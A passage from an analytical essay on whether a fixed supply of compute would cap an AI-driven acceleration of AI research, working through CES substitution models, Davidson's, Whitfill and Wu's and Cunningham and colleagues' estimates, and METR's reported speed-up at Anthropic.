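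If *ρ* is negative and *K* stays at 1, *L^ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. This leaves only the compute term, so the pace can never exceed *α*^(1/*ρ*). The table shows the pace as a multiple of today's, with equal weights.

| *ρ* | *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
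| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the rows are still close together, so an early speed-up says little about the eventual limit.

The limits also depend on the assumption of equal weights. In a laboratory that minimises its costs, *α* is compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and its total R&D expenses were $7.81 billion, which suggests a share of nearly two thirds. Raising *α* from one half to two thirds lowers the limit from 32 to about 8 when *ρ* is −0.2, and from 5.7 to about 3 when *ρ* is −0.4.

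Even if a fixed supply of compute limits the pace of progress, progress can still accelerate until it gets close to that limit. If ideas also become harder to find, progress then slows.

### Estimates from manufacturing

Tom Davidson sets out this argument, and then disputes it, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He quotes a post from Epoch AI that uses an estimate for US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, which makes *ρ* about −0.4. The post concludes that an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates of *ρ* run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply a maximum speed-up of about 2 to 100 times.

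Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed for another project was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best, which is above the limit of 5.7. Estimates of *ρ* over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around the input they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

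These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish a specific higher number. Davidson's range, from −0.2 to 0, rests mainly on his judgement that a limit below 10 is implausible and a limit below 30 is somewhat implausible. He formed that view partly by asking AI researchers what they could do with abundant thinking. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

One of his arguments fails when the supply of chips is fixed. He points out that enough AI researchers could, in principle, replace experiments completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But these researchers also run on chips, and simulating an experiment this way would use far more chips than running it.

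### Whether better algorithms make tests cheaper

Davidson's stronger reply is that research depends on experiments rather than on chips as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. In the CES function with *ρ* at −0.4, ten times as many experiments would raise the limit from 5.7 to 57, and further efficiency gains would keep raising it.

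The counterargument is that a laboratory needs to run experiments close in size to its largest models, such as ones that each use 1% of its compute. More efficient algorithms make a model of that size more capable, but they don't change how many such experiments the laboratory can run on its chips.

Davidson answers that smaller experiments may be enough, and the evidence supports this for most adjustments to existing designs. He also argues that if progress depended on the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run, it should have slowed over the past decade. That number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress did not slow.

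Growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues support his premise. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of frontier-size runs that the world's chips can support falls by 18% to 34% a year.

This is good evidence against an extreme bottleneck, in which only near-frontier tests matter, but weaker evidence about the effect of a fixed supply of compute. Headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, which may have made up for some of the missing large tests. The supply of chips for smaller experiments also grew throughout. Nobody has yet observed a leading laboratory trying to keep up its pace without new chips.

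### Better choices in place of more tests

Davidson says researchers could also get more from each experiment by designing it better, stopping it early or generating better ideas. He adds that the CES function treats inputs like links in a chain, while AI research has several routes to progress and may need only one that doesn't require much compute.

Controlled tests confirm that better choices save compute. Janus and the best model in *TasteVal* each saved more than half. However, halving the compute per result only doubles the maximum pace, so an improver with a fixed stock of chips would have to keep finding savings like this for progress to keep accelerating.

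Selecting the best ideas probably can't by itself make each test much more valuable if the values of ideas follow a bell curve. With perfect predictions, the best of 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. Drafting a thousand times as many ideas would then make each test only about 50% more valuable. Drafting more ideas would help much more if a few rare ones were worth far more than all the rest, as the transformer was.

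Overall, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. An earlier report, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weighed the feedback from better AI against diminishing returns and set *ρ* to 0. Davidson now thinks 0 was probably a little too high. By his own formula, the results for −0.2 and 0 already differ threefold when labour has grown 1,000-fold, although he writes that the difference matters little until growth reaches about 100,000-fold.

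### What laboratories' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure substitution in AI research itself. They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on prices. If a laboratory minimises its costs, then

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* ln(*w*/*r*),

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with a *σ* of 2 uses about 20% more compute per employee, and one with a *σ* of 0.5 only about 5% more.

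The first model gives a *σ* of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour replace each other easily and that a fixed supply of compute doesn't limit the pace of progress. The second model uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, and gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, adding labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

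The models reach different conclusions because the first uses the price of raw compute and the second uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment. Over the period, laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute instead of wages. Raw compute was getting much cheaper, so in the first model they appear to be switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. But near-frontier experiments were getting more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. In the second model, laboratories therefore appear to be spending more on something they couldn't do without.

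The data are too poor to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. The exact fraction doesn't affect *σ*, but changes in it over time would. The assumption also means, as they acknowledge, that the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in their data, although the second model is supposed to measure how that number and labour work together. Finally, the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the second model's equation, which probably helps explain why the equation fits almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.98).

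Even if we accept the second model, some substitution is still possible. With the larger of the two standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report, the 95% interval for *σ* reaches about 0.72, roughly the manufacturing figure.

They also work out when the growth of algorithms would become explosive with everything else fixed. Let *φ* measure how past progress affects further progress, with values below 1 meaning that proportional improvements get harder to find, and let *λ* measure how much of the extra research effort survives the waste of working in parallel. The condition is

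- *φ* + *λ* > 1 if *σ* is above 1
- *φ* + (1 − *α*)*λ* > 1 if *σ* is exactly 1
- *φ* > 1 if *σ* is below 1.

If *φ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.7, growth explodes when *σ* is above 1, because *φ* + *λ* is 1.2, which exceeds 1. When *σ* is 1 and the weights are equal, only half of *λ* counts, so the sum is 0.85 and progress doesn't explode, although its pace has no limit. When *σ* is below 1, growth explodes only if improvements become easier to find as they accumulate. In that case, progress would have exploded even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

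### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a production function. They ask whether a gain in capability leads to enough further research progress to produce another gain at least as large, with no growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Acceleration sustains itself if

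*a* × *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the return to research, *b* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and *c* is the number of points gained per unit of (logarithmic) improvement in algorithms.

They set *a* to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A regression of ECI scores on training compute gives a *c* of about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if *b* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point raises research effort by 15%. This eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, which adds about one more point.

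Their rough estimate of *b* is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering tasks. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.35, and so on, so the loop adds about 1.4 points beyond the first before it dies out.

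Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Also, speeding up people's tasks speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research needs more than labour. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If so, the latest point could be above the threshold while the average over all 16 is below it.

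The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and their paper lists other estimates of that rate. If research effort still triples each year, a tenfold yearly improvement would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates would raise it to about 18% at frontier scale, where they put the improvement at 2.5-fold, and to about 42% for small models, where they put it at 1.5-fold.

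A loop above the threshold today may also fall below it later, because extra research labour adds less as it grows relative to the supply of experiments. Suppose a loop starts out twice as strong as acceleration requires, compute and labour have equal weights in the CES function, and the number of experiments is fixed. If *ρ* is −0.2, acceleration stops once AI has multiplied research labour by about 240. If *ρ* is −0.4, it stops at about 16. Acceleration lasts longer if better algorithms also reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

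Each round of self-improvement also takes time. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity by a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If a new model always took at least three months to build, a laboratory could complete at most four rounds a year, however much it gained in each.

### Estimates of a weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. If he defines strength as Cunningham and colleagues do, his estimate implies that *a* × *b* × *c* is 0.1 to 0.2, while theirs is nearly 0.6.

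The table shows the productivity gain each strength implies, using Cunningham and colleagues' values for *a* and *c* and the same 16-point rise in capability.

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.11 |
| 1.6 times | 3.0% | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9.1% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 16.8% | 1.01 |

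Naam's range corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times. The two estimates therefore differ mostly in how much they assume AI already helps, and Cunningham and colleagues think their own fourfold input is too high.

Naam cites OpenAI's internal data as evidence that benchmarks overstate this help. In July, OpenAI's models completed research tasks without human intervention 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. A rule of thumb based on ECI scores would predict about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but a 16-fold gap is hard to dismiss. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel helps with many separate problems but adds much less on the hardest ones. If he is right, a million copies of a model shouldn't be treated as equivalent to a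 million researchers.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who fitted a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also cites an opposing argument from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI to master AI research as quickly as it mastered mathematics, because machines can check the results. He argues that each automated researcher could then do about 50 times as much work a week as a person.

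Patel's figure is for labour. A compute bottleneck would reduce its effect on progress, though the speedup could still be dramatic. With labour and experiments weighted equally and experiments held fixed, 50 times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.4, 4.9 times if it is −0.2, and 7.1 times if it is 0.

### Newer figures from inside a laboratory

One of Naam's arguments was that progress showed no sign of speeding up. In November 2026, METR published evidence that it had sped up, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unlike Naam, METR had access to results from unreleased models.

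The estimated acceleration depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's analyses and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the 1.9 figure is used, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

That result fits almost any value of *ρ*. With equal weights, quadrupling labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast if *ρ* is −1, 1.8 times if it is −0.4, and 2 times if it is 0. METR's finding is therefore evidence that AI is helping, but not of where a compute limit might lie.

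In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect, saying that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Taken at face value, this would put the loop close to the threshold. It would be just above the threshold if the internal model were only 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4.8 was already that far ahead, so the internal model's lead is probably larger. The reported figure had also doubled in the few months since staff were using Mythos 5. If capability rose by less than about 4.5 points in that time, the latest step was above the threshold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

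Compute was not fixed during this period either. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes sceptics who reply that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. Both could be right, because training is only one use of compute and Tadepalli attributes much of the speed-up to R&D compute. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other proposed explanations, including a one-time jump, overfitting to the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning.

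METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for this question.

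### Algorithms that need larger models

A fixed supply of compute could also limit capability directly, even if experiments never ran short. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory also gets more training compute.

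The formula is deliberately extreme, but it has some historical basis, since most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. If future gains follow that pattern, a laboratory with a fixed amount of training compute could not match past rates of algorithmic progress. Choosing experiments more skillfully would not remove this limit, but it could lead the improver to changes that help at the model size it can already train.

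In practice, better AI earns money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a larger model, where revenue pays for training, experiments and inference. They expect these economic loops to be slower than the research loop and leave estimating them to later work. So even if fixed compute would stop an acceleration, a growing supply might keep it going as fast as companies can build data centres.

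### How skill at choosing experiments enters the models

In the CES function, better judgement could count as extra labour or as extra experiments. If it counts as labour, it can't raise the pace above 5.7 when *ρ* is −0.4. But if it makes every experiment twice as informative, it works like doubling the number of experiments, and the limit rises to about 11.

Whitfill and Wu include something close to the second kind in *x*, the number of small experiments that can replace one at full size. They keep *x* constant, so it affects neither their estimate of *σ* nor the conditions for an explosion. But if an improver gets better at learning from small tests as it becomes more capable, *x* grows with each round and near-frontier tests become less of a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues instead include judgement in *b*, the extra research effort from one more ECI point. They mention a lack of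 taste as one reason people might remain a bottleneck, but leave modelling it to future work.

*TasteVal* measures the second kind, because it expresses a model's skill as the amount of experimental compute it saves. If that saving kept growing as fast as it has since December 2025, and also applied to large experiments, it would matter more than almost any plausible value of *ρ*. So far the evidence comes from small tasks.

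Few studies measure skill at choosing experiments separately, because most measures of productivity combine it with everything else a researcher does. A laboratory can count merged code changes or ask its staff how much faster they work, but neither shows whether they chose better experiments. A poor choice is hard to detect because nobody knows what the rejected experiment would have found. Repeating a comparison like *TasteVal* with large training runs would use much of the compute that better choices are supposed to save.

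Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, which they admit would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but answers about a doubling would reveal little about *ρ*. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise the pace of progress by 41% if *ρ* is 0, 38% if it is −0.4 and 33% if it is −1, and no manager could tell these apart. A hundred times the researchers would multiply the pace by 10, 3.9 or 2, but no manager has experience of such an increase. Neither question would separate the effect of better judgement from that of more labour, unless laboratories also asked what the same number of researchers could achieve by choosing better experiments.
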